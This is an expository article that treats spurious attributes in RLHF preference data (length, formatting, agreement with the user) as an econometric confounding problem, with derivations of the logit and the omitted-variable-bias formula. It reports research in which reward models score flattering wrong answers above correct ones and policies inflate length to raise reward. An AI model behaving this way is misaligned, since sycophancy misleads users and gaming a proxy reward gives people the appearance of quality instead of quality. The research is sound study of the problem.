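# Spurious attributes in preference data as an econometric confounding problem

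## Why can learning a reward from comparisons be treated as estimating demand?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and these choices make up the preference data. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives any response a score, so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

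Since the early 1970s, economists have worked on the closely related problem of using people's purchases to infer how much each feature of a product, including its price, adds to or takes away from its appeal. Their standard formula for this, the logit, is the same one developers use to fit reward models.

Both fields also have to separate the effects of correlated attributes on choices. People's choices between responses depend partly on surface attributes, which are measurable features such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. Developers mostly care about quality, the part of a response's value that they want the reward to capture. Long and well-formatted responses are often better, just as expensive products are often better made, so a record of choices does not show whether surface attributes or quality influenced the person choosing. Economists have several methods for separating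 the effect of price from that of quality, and these might also separate the effect of length from that of quality.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three methods that developers combine after a model's initial training on large amounts of text: fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

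To collect preference data, a developer typically has annotators hold a conversation with a model, read two replies and mark the better one. Many interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers it, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often keep only which reply was preferred before training. Companies buy much of this work from specialist vendors. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs around $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks. Some companies also ask users of their products to choose between two replies, and many teams have another language model do the judging. Developers of the leading models have not disclosed how much of their data comes from people and how much from AI judges.

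A preference label records only which response the annotator liked better, and both responses may be wrong or both excellent. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's reply, which was correct and also many times longer. A reward model can't determine from this record how much credit to give the correct name and how much to give the extra sentences.

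To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score r. They then adjust the model to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order.

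Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of features, this procedure amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The features are numbers from inside the language model, 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They have no labels such as "accuracy" or "length", although some combination of them could easily track length.

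In the last step, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model is an estimate, optimizing the policy too heavily for its scores can produce responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore maximize the average score minus a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference data, using the same logistic formula but no separate reward model.

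### Deriving the formula from utility

The loss uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to estimate the "playing strengths" of competitors, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

Economists arrived at the same rule from a theory of consumer choice. Daniel McFadden, who wanted to forecast how commuters would travel, set out the approach in a Berkeley working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). It rests on a random utility model, in which people pick the option with the highest utility and the analyst can measure only part of that utility. For two options:

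U(A) = v(A) + e(A)

U(B) = v(B) + e(B)

Here v is the measured part of utility, which depends on features the analyst has recorded, and e is everything else. The person picks A when U(A) is larger than U(B). This happens when e(B) is smaller than e(A) + d, where d = v(A) − v(B) is A's lead in measured utility.

To get a probability out of this, the analyst has to assume a distribution for e. McFadden's choice was the extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, with independent draws for each option. The chance that a draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). For a given value x of e(A), the chance that the person picks A is therefore exp(−exp(−(x + d))). Averaging this over all values of x, each weighted by its density exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)), and substituting t = exp(−x), leaves a simple integral:

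P(A over B) = ∫ exp( −t · (1 + exp(−d)) ) dt, from 0 to infinity

= 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = σ( v(A) − v(B) )

With the score r in place of v, this is the Bradley-Terry model. It is also McFadden's logit with two options. The general logit gives each option a probability of exp(v) divided by the sum of exp(v) over all the options, which simplifies to the formula above when the only options are A and B. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

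The formulas therefore match exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the RLHF preference model as a binary logit, and fitting a reward model as maximum likelihood estimation of a choice model. In the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo likewise equates "utility" in choice models with "reward" in reinforcement learning.

The economists' derivation adds an account of where the randomness comes from. Earlier psychologists had regarded choice itself as random. McFadden regarded each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's incomplete information, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). On this reading, e contains real features of the options that people noticed and the analyst did not record. The derivation assumes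 that these features are unrelated to the recorded ones, but nothing guarantees it.

### What cancels and what does not

Only the difference in utility affects the choice. Suppose each response's utility includes a term c that depends only on the prompt, such as how interesting the question is. Both U(A) and U(B) contain c, so it cancels when the two are compared. The same is true of anything about the annotator that raises or lowers both utilities by the same amount, such as a generous mood.

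This cancellation automatically removes many possible sources of error, and DPO depends on it. Liu and colleagues show that DPO's formula for the reward contains a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Computing that sum is infeasible, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two responses to that prompt.

Adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons within a prompt cannot show whether its responses are good in absolute terms. The unit of utility is also arbitrary, because doubling every v and every e would not change anyone's choice. Analysts therefore fix the spread of e and measure utility relative to it.

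Pairing responses by prompt removes differences between easy and hard questions, but it does not remove length or any other attribute on which the two responses differ. The better of two answers to the same question may also be the longer one, and pairing does not correct for this.

One weakness of the formula is that it assumes an extreme-value distribution for convenience. Assuming normally distributed errors instead gives a slightly different model, the probit. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) estimates the policy without assuming a shape for the distribution. A more basic limitation is that every option gets a single score. As Fang and colleagues note, no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a single score also averages over annotators whose tastes differ. A demand study that uses a plain logit makes the same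 assumptions, so these weaknesses are a weak argument against borrowing from economics, but they do limit what either field can conclude from the formula.

### How the terms correspond

The table below matches the main terms of a demand study with those of reward modelling.

| Demand study | Reward modelling | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Response | Closely. In both cases a person picks one option from a set, here a set of two. |
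| Price | Length, or another surface attribute | Partly. Buyers dislike paying, while annotators may like length. |
| Unmeasured product quality | Unmeasured response quality | Closely. The person choosing can perceive it, but the data have no column for it. |
| Market | Prompt | Partly. Both determine which options are on offer, but a market has many buyers and a prompt may have a single annotator. |
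| Consumer | Annotator, human or AI | Partly. Consumers spend their own money and live with the result. |
| Firm | Policy | Partly. Firms set prices deliberately, while a policy produces length and quality together as it writes. |

The row on unmeasured quality matters most for what follows. *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* (2026) gives visual design and user friendliness as examples of product attributes that are hard to capture in standard numeric data. For a response, the equivalents would be merits such as correctness, relevance or a well-chosen example. The reward model takes the full text as input, so in one sense it has access to all of these merits, but it has no label that separates them from the response's length.

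*Estimating Discrete Choice Demand Models with Sparse Market-Product Shocks* (2025) explains that, in the standard economic model, firms can observe a product characteristic that the analyst cannot, and their prices may depend on it. This is why price and unmeasured quality move together. The length of a language model's responses is also correlated with unmeasured quality, because a thorough answer usually takes more words than a careless one. This holds even though the model does not, at least at first, set length to suit a buyer. The model becomes more like a firm over time. Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect comparisons on responses from recent versions of the model in training. After the first round, the responses therefore come from a policy that earlier rewards have already shaped.

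The consumer row also needs a caveat. Economists infer revealed preference from real purchases and stated preference from choices in an experiment. Paid annotation is closer to stated preference, because an annotator who picks the longer of two answers does not then have to use it.

### Better products cost more

Suppose a shop sells a $10 umbrella and a sturdier $30 one. Each extra dollar of price lowers a buyer's utility by 0.05, and the sturdier frame raises it by 2.5. The $30 umbrella's utility is therefore higher by 2.5 − (20 × 0.05) = 1.5, and the logit formula predicts that about 82% of buyers will choose that umbrella.

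Now suppose that an analyst has data on prices and sales but not on sturdiness, and sees that 82% of buyers chose the umbrella that cost $20 more. A model based on price alone can fit this only if each extra dollar raises utility by 0.075. This estimate has the wrong sign, since taken literally it means that people enjoy paying more.

Economists call an attribute endogenous when it is correlated with the unobserved part of utility, which biases its estimated coefficient. Price is endogenous here because the analyst left out sturdiness, which is correlated with price. The coefficient on price therefore absorbed the effect of sturdiness, an error called omitted variable bias. *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models* (Petrin and Train, 2009) found the same problem in real data, where demand for television packages appeared to rise with price until the estimates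 were corrected for unmeasured quality.

Confounding can affect data on individual choices even though no single shopper can move the market price. *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models* (Petrin and Train, 2003) explains that desirable products are more expensive, and each shopper wants them for the same features that raise their prices, so price is still correlated with the unobserved part of that shopper's utility. Similarly, annotators have no influence over how long the responses are, but if better responses tend to be longer, a coefficient on length will include part of the effect of quality.

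The size and even the direction of the bias are uncertain for length. Longer answers may contain more substance, which biases the coefficient on length upward. Models may also pad answers that have little substance, which biases it downward.

Economists have three main tools for the problem, which appear here only in outline:

- An instrument is a variable that shifts the endogenous attribute, is unrelated to unobserved utility, and affects choices only through that attribute, a condition known as the exclusion restriction. A tax on umbrellas in one town but not the next might qualify, since it changes the price without making any umbrella sturdier.
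- A control function starts from a first regression that predicts price from the instruments and the measured features, and uses the residual, which is the part of price that this regression fails to explain. The analyst adds a term built from that residual to the choice model, where it absorbs the part of price that moves with unmeasured quality.
- A fixed effect is a separate constant for each group, such as each market or each language model, that absorbs everything constant within the group. A fixed effect for each umbrella brand would account for a brand's general sturdiness, but not for differences between two umbrellas of the same brand.

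### A different aim

The two fields want different things from the same equation. In a simplified form, with quality and length as the only systematic influences, the utility of a response is:

U = quality + b × length + e

In demand estimation, price takes the place of length, and economists usually want its coefficient, b, which determines how many customers a firm would lose by raising its price or how a merger would affect consumers. They need to control for unmeasured quality only to estimate b correctly. In reward modelling, developers instead want to remove b × length and train the policy on the utility that remains. Kallus describes a similar shift in target, from the utility parameters that econometricians estimate to the policy that developers ultimately care about.

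A reward model can therefore predict choices very well and still be a poor guide to quality, since predicting choices requires only the sum of the two terms. McFadden's best-known forecast shows that an accurate prediction can rest on a partly wrong explanation. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened around San Francisco, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. Yet McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus.

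A demand forecast can still be accurate despite offsetting errors of that kind, but a corrected reward may not be. Suppose a reward model correctly scores response A 1.5 higher than response B, and A is 200 words longer. If each extra word is worth b = 0.005 to annotators, length accounts for 1.0 of the difference, and A is still better by 0.5. If b = 0.01, length accounts for 2.0, and B is better by 0.5. Both values of b fit the observed choices between A and B equally well, but correcting the reward with the first would train the policy to favor A, while the second would train it to favor B.

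## How strongly do length, formatting and agreement with the user sway choices and learned rewards?

Correcting a reward for length requires an estimate of how much length matters. Researchers have measured this at three stages. They can count how often people choose the longer response, check how far a reward model's scores rise with length, or compare the length of a policy's responses before and after training. These measures can differ widely even for the same data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied a dataset in which the longer answer won only 56% of human comparisons, yet after training on it, their policy wrote answers more than twice as long as before.

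Most of these measurements also don't estimate the coefficient b, because they combine people's taste for length with any real advantage of longer answers. The exceptions are experiments that change one attribute without changing the content.

### Counting length and rating sycophancy

Length is easy to measure by counting characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures formatting by counting line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) records only whether a response contains a list. These measures have little error but are crude. A yes-or-no record, for example, treats a response with one short list the same as one made up entirely of lists.

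Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, is harder to measure because it depends on what the user said. Agreeing is appropriate when the user is right. Researchers can put a wrong answer into the user's message and check whether the response agrees with it, but this only works for questions with a settled answer. For ordinary conversations, they usually ask another language model to rate the responses.

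Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that current research does not check them against people's perceptions. A single rating may also combine several behaviors. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three kinds of sycophancy. A classifier that used only the text of the responses identified the right kind just 57.8% of the time.

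Errors in rating the responses can bias the estimates. Suppose people choose the more sycophantic of two responses 60% of the time, but the rater mislabels which one that is in a random 20% of pairs. The measured rate will be (0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 56%, which understates the effect. Errors that are not random can bias the estimate in either direction. If the rater mistakes politeness for sycophancy, for example, the estimated effect of sycophancy will include some of the effect of politeness.

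### Length

People choose longer responses somewhat more often. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models. The preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. In a separate dataset with GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239.

Singhal and colleagues traced the effect of length from the data to the policy by training a reward model and then a policy for each of three datasets. The labels came from human annotators in WebGPT, from upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site in Stack, and from prompting a model for good and bad replies in RLCD. The correlations in the table are between scores and lengths among eight responses to the same prompt.

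| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after policy training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

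Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in score was not due to length. They sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average scores within each bin, where length hardly varies. On WebGPT, improvements within bins made up only 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from a shift to longer answers.

The 2% figure is somewhat fragile because the trained policy's answers were so long that few length bins contained responses from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, answers grew only to 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack's share is higher partly because its starting answers were already close to the length limit.

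The length-only reward was highest at a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models standing in for human annotators compared each policy's answers with the starting model's, and policies trained on length alone won about as often as those trained on the learned reward.

These judges may favor long answers, but that does not fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it won only 48% of the WebGPT comparisons, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the policy trained on length. They suggest that training for length, while penalizing departures from the starting model, may produce more descriptive answers. On this test, the learned reward models added almost nothing to a simple length target, although training on that target may also have improved qualities other than length.

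More recent reward models depend on length much less. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. On the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the benchmark's leaderboard at the time.

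Those correlations pool responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect that some prompts get responses that are both longer and higher-scoring. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation across the five models was only 0.10. The corresponding figures for Singhal and colleagues' reward models were 0.55 to 0.72, though on different prompts.

A reward model can be biased about length even when the correlation is weak. Fein and colleagues also gave the models grade-school math questions, each with one incorrect and one correct answer. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words. The correct answers were either concise, averaging 171 words, or padded versions of the concise ones, averaging 477. The older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several newer models picked it less often. Fein and colleagues point to the newer models'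 training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses.

Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the models that overcorrected, yet its scores rise with length on RewardBench 2, so the raw correlation and the controlled comparison have opposite signs. The two tests used different kinds of prompts, which may explain some of this difference. One would also expect it if the longer responses on RewardBench 2 were better in other ways.

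Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, likewise found that the math reward models they used as baselines gave lower scores to longer solutions. They compared solutions to different problems, so some of this could be due to problem difficulty, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting by taking responses with a feature such as bold text, removing only that feature, and having several models compare the two versions. If the feature made no difference, the version with it would win about half the time. The table gives that version's win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and with three open reward models.

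| | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |

With 200 pairs per feature, chance could move these figures by about 7 points in either direction, so most of the effects are real. They also vary a lot between models. All four favored bold text, but GPT-4 favored emoji while FsfairX penalized them. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several biases, yet it favors lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

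A win rate measures how consistently a feature raises the score but gives little information about the size of the increase. Even a tiny bonus for bold text would make the bold version win every comparison between otherwise identical responses. A harder test is whether style can outweigh correctness. RM-Bench allows this test because it presents correct and incorrect answers in several styles. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it in *SteerRM* to test six reward models built on Llama 3.1.

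When both answers had the same style, the models picked the correct one 74% of the time on average. This rose to 88% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, when the incorrect answer did. The Tulu reward model scored 92% and 34% in those two cases.

The styles in RM-Bench differ in length as well as formatting, so formatting may not explain the whole gap. Sun and colleagues found ten features inside each reward model that responded to markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists, bold text and code blocks. Turning these features off reduced the average gap between favorable and unfavorable styles from 42 points to about 30. Markdown therefore accounts for part of the gap, and the rest could come from length or from formatting signals that the ten features missed.

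People share some of these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one response contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users also favored bold text and exclamation marks, though generally less strongly than GPT-4 did. The users had no similar preference for emoji or links.

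### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated how much agreement with the user affects annotators' choices. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression of the annotators' choices on these ratings. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

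Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response was chosen, but no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% is a utility difference of only 0.24 in the logit. The true effects could be larger, because random errors in GPT-4's ratings would shrink the coefficients and the statistical method also pulled them toward zero. Truthfulness also raised the chance of being chosen, so annotators were rewarding more than agreement.

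Sharma and colleagues also tested how often the reward model used to train Claude 2 would score a flattering wrong answer above a correct one, using prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. A reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions and less often on the others.

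The 95% figure probably overstates the effect of agreement. Sharma and colleagues used a related reward model to pick each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these replies were unusually persuasive. The bare corrections also gave no explanation, so the two replies differed in detail as well as agreement.

Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic reply, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up, and they were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. The experiment was therefore more a test of whether a persuasive falsehood could fool a third party than of whether people like being agreed with.

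Recent reward models still favor agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong answer to the user's message. The models then favored that wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The older DeBERTa model did worst, favoring the user's answer about equally often whether it was right (60%) or wrong (63%). But AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the recent models, also favored the user's wrong answer 58% of the time.

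Language models acting as judges may be more susceptible to sycophancy than people are. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite responses to make them more sycophantic. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and reward models chose it at a similar rate, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Preference data labelled by these models could therefore favor sycophancy even if human annotators are indifferent to it.

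### How a slight skew becomes a large one

On WebGPT, the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons, which is odds of about 1.26 to 1. Suppose that a reward model learns nothing about quality and gives the longer answer the same lead in every pair. The loss is then smallest when that lead is:

ln(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23

The longer answer now scores higher in every pair, though only by a small margin. The score averages out the noise in annotators' choices.

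Policy training then increases the effect. In theory, the policy that maximizes the average score minus the penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of giving one response over another by exp(lead / λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty. Singhal and colleagues used λ = 0.04, which gives:

exp(0.23 / 0.04) ≈ 300

If the starting model were equally likely to write either answer, the fully trained policy would write the longer one about 300 times as often. Training usually stops well short of this, and real reward models also learn something about quality. But the WebGPT reward model's correlation of 0.72 with length implies that length accounted for roughly half of the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt. The average answer length then grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

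Length can also dominate because it is easier to learn than quality. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models still had low confidence on most training pairs. The models became confident mainly on pairs where the longer response had won, and their confident mistakes came mainly on pairs where the shorter response had won. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length stayed at 0.62 even after the researchers balanced the data so that winning responses were not longer on average.

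Zhang and colleagues showed that very few examples are enough to make a reward model favor bold text or lists. They removed all pairs containing either feature from a dataset, then added a small number in which the preferred response differed from the other only in having the feature. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, 0.14% raised it from 51% to 71.5%. A natural skew of the same size would probably have a smaller effect, because other differences between the responses could also explain the choices.

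Yang and colleagues used a much larger skew. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in their training data. In the test data they added it to both kinds equally often, so it no longer predicted which response was chosen. A standard reward model trained on the skewed data was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on the original data.

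The policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with DPO used bold text and lists more than the starting model did, even when the reward model's training data contained neither. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score during training. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a policy trained this way was about as biased as one trained once on a fixed set of 60,000.

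Sycophancy grows less predictably. Sharma and colleagues found that two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning: praising work because the user liked it, and repeating the user's mistakes. But when they instead used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, repetition of mistakes and answers that conformed to the user's beliefs both became less common. The reward model also favored truthful responses, and that preference seems to have had the larger effect in this setting.

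Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families at successive stages of training. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent before fine-tuning and present in every fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning usually starts with example answers and only later uses preferences, so skewed preference data may not be the only source of the behavior.

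## When is such an attribute a confound, and when is it something people value?

A longer response can win a comparison because its length was useful, because the annotator likes long responses, or because something else made the response both longer and better. The reward should include the value of useful length, but perhaps not a mere liking for length. In the last case, length had no effect on the choice, and subtracting it from the reward would remove some of the quality that came with it. The same distinctions apply to formatting and agreement with the user.

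### Four reasons why longer responses win

Length sometimes helps the reader. A beginner may be able to follow a solution that spells out every step but not a terse one that uses the same method and reaches the same answer. How much length helps also depends on the task. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that a good summary is more concise than a good piece of creative writing. An extra paragraph that improves a story could therefore make a summary worse.

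Where a longer response is more useful, removing the effect of length would make the reward worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Bu and colleagues that tested two corrections, one that balanced the lengths in the training data and one that gave length a separate output in the reward model. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favor the longer response. Failure here means disagreeing with the annotators, so the extra length may have been useful, or the annotators may simply have liked longer responses.

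Annotators may also like length for its own sake, or take it as a sign of accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of the model's confidence. People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a correct answer above an incorrect one about 54% of the time with long explanations, compared with 57% with only the confidence statement. Participants rated answers one at a time instead of choosing between two, but an annotator who trusts a long answer more will probably also choose it more often.

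In other cases, length merely accompanies quality that the analyst has not measured. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality and had practicing lawyers compare them. The output meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and the lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time. They could have reached the same verdicts by judging only the legal analysis or only the length.

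Finally, the context may affect both the text and the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other users, receive more complex answers, and are more likely to prefer detail. Pooling their choices with everyone else's can exaggerate the average taste for length. Suppose experts are 20% of users and value each unit of length at 0.5, while other users do not care about length. The average taste is then 0.1. But if length differences have four times the variance in the experts' pairs, those pairs carry half the weight in a regression, and the estimate is 0.25.

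The table compares what would happen in each case if someone lengthened a response and changed nothing else.

| Why longer responses win | Effect of added length on quality | Effect of added length on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Length helps the reader | Raises it | People choose the response more often |
| Annotators like length | None | People choose the response more often |
| Length accompanies unmeasured quality | None | None |
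| Context affects both text and choice | Depends on the reader | Differs between groups of annotators |

An ideal experiment of this kind would show whether length affects choices. It would not show whether people choose longer responses because the extra length is useful or merely because they like length, since they would choose the longer response more often in both cases. Distinguishing these two reasons requires a measure of quality that does not come from the choices.

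### The omitted variable bias formula

The size of the bias from an omitted variable follows from a short calculation. Let every term stand for the difference between response A and response B, and suppose that

utility = a × quality + b × length + error

where the error is unrelated to both quality and length. The analyst has data on length but none on quality. Quality can always be split into a part that rises in proportion to length and a remainder:

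quality = g × length + r, with g = Cov(length, quality) / Var(length)

Here g is the slope from a regression of quality on length. This choice of g makes the remainder r uncorrelated with length, since Cov(length, r) = Cov(length, quality) − g × Var(length) = 0. Substituting for quality gives:

utility = (b + a × g) × length + (a × r + error)

A regression of utility on length alone therefore estimates b + a × g, so the bias is a × g. The bias is large when people care a lot about quality and quality rises steeply with length. It is zero if either a or g is zero, and negative if longer responses tend to be worse.

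In the umbrella example, the bias was 2.5 / 20 = 0.125 per dollar, which turned the true coefficient of −0.05 into 0.075.

The formula does not include the number of comparisons, so a larger dataset of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about DPO. In the paper's model, a policy can learn to rely on an irrelevant attribute either because chosen responses have more of it on average or because it is correlated with features that matter. Both causes depend only on the distribution of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons from that distribution removes neither.

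### The running example

An invented dataset with known answers makes it possible to check what each correction achieves. The running example has three ingredients, again defined as differences between two responses to the same prompt:

- z is wordiness that adds nothing, such as restating the question. Its variance is 1.
- m is substance, which takes up space and improves the response. Its variance is 1.
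- e is merit that takes no extra words, such as giving the right date instead of a wrong one. Its variance is 0.5.

All three are normally distributed with mean zero and independent of each other. They determine length, quality and utility as follows:

length = z + m

quality = m + e

utility = quality + 0.2 × length + logistic error

As in McFadden's derivation, the probability of choosing A is σ(quality + 0.2 × length), where 0.2 is the true taste for length per unit of, say, 100 words.

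An analyst who records only length cannot tell whether a longer response contains more padding or more substance. If A is 2 units longer than B and the whole difference is padding (z = 2), A is no better than B, but its lead in utility is 0.4 and annotators choose it 60% of the time. If the whole difference is substance (m = 2), A's lead is 2.4 and annotators choose it 92% of the time.

Across all pairs, length has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Its covariance with quality is 1, because m is the only ingredient they share. This gives g = 1/2, and the slope on length becomes:

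0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7

The effect of quality accounts for 0.5 of the apparent taste for length. If the analyst could measure quality exactly and include it, a logit would recover the true coefficients, 1 for quality and 0.2 for length.

The analyst, however, observes choices, not utility. A logit fitted to the choices with length alone gives a coefficient of about 0.6, because the part of quality unrelated to length, r, is now part of the error. The variance of r is 1.5 − 0.5² × 2 = 1 and that of the logistic error is π²/3 ≈ 3.29, for a total of 4.29. The spread of the combined error is therefore √(4.29 / 3.29) ≈ 1.14 times that of the logistic error alone. Because a logit measures utility relative to the spread of the logistic error, its coefficient shrinks to roughly 0.7 / 1.14 ≈ 0.61. The exact figure is slightly lower because the combined error is not logistic.

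This shrinkage happens even when the omitted variable is unrelated to length, whereas in an ordinary linear regression, leaving out an unrelated variable would only add noise. Petrin and Train raise a similar issue for demand models, where the unobserved variation left after a correction can still affect the estimates if the analyst assumes the wrong distribution for it. In the running example, the shrinkage hides some of the bias, since 0.6 is closer to the truth than 0.7.

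The longer response wins about 65% of the comparisons in the invented data, which is fairly realistic, since Singhal and colleagues found 63% in RLCD. The example combines a taste for length with an omitted variable. It leaves out the other two cases, since added words in the data help the reader only if they bring substance, and all annotators have the same taste.

### What is missing if everyone reads the same text?

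The comparison with demand estimation seems flawed. Shoppers know things about a product that the analyst does not, but an annotator sees only the text of two responses, and the reward model receives the same text. If that text contains everything that influenced the choice, it is unclear what the reward model could be omitting.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's analysis partly supports this objection. They show that the choices in a dataset reveal how people would choose between any two responses if three conditions hold. Each label must reflect the pair the annotator actually saw, the assignment of pairs must be unrelated to annotators' tastes, and every possible pair must have some chance of appearing. They emphasize that the second condition, called unconfoundedness, concerns who scores the texts and not what the texts contain, so unmeasured merits in a response do not violate it.

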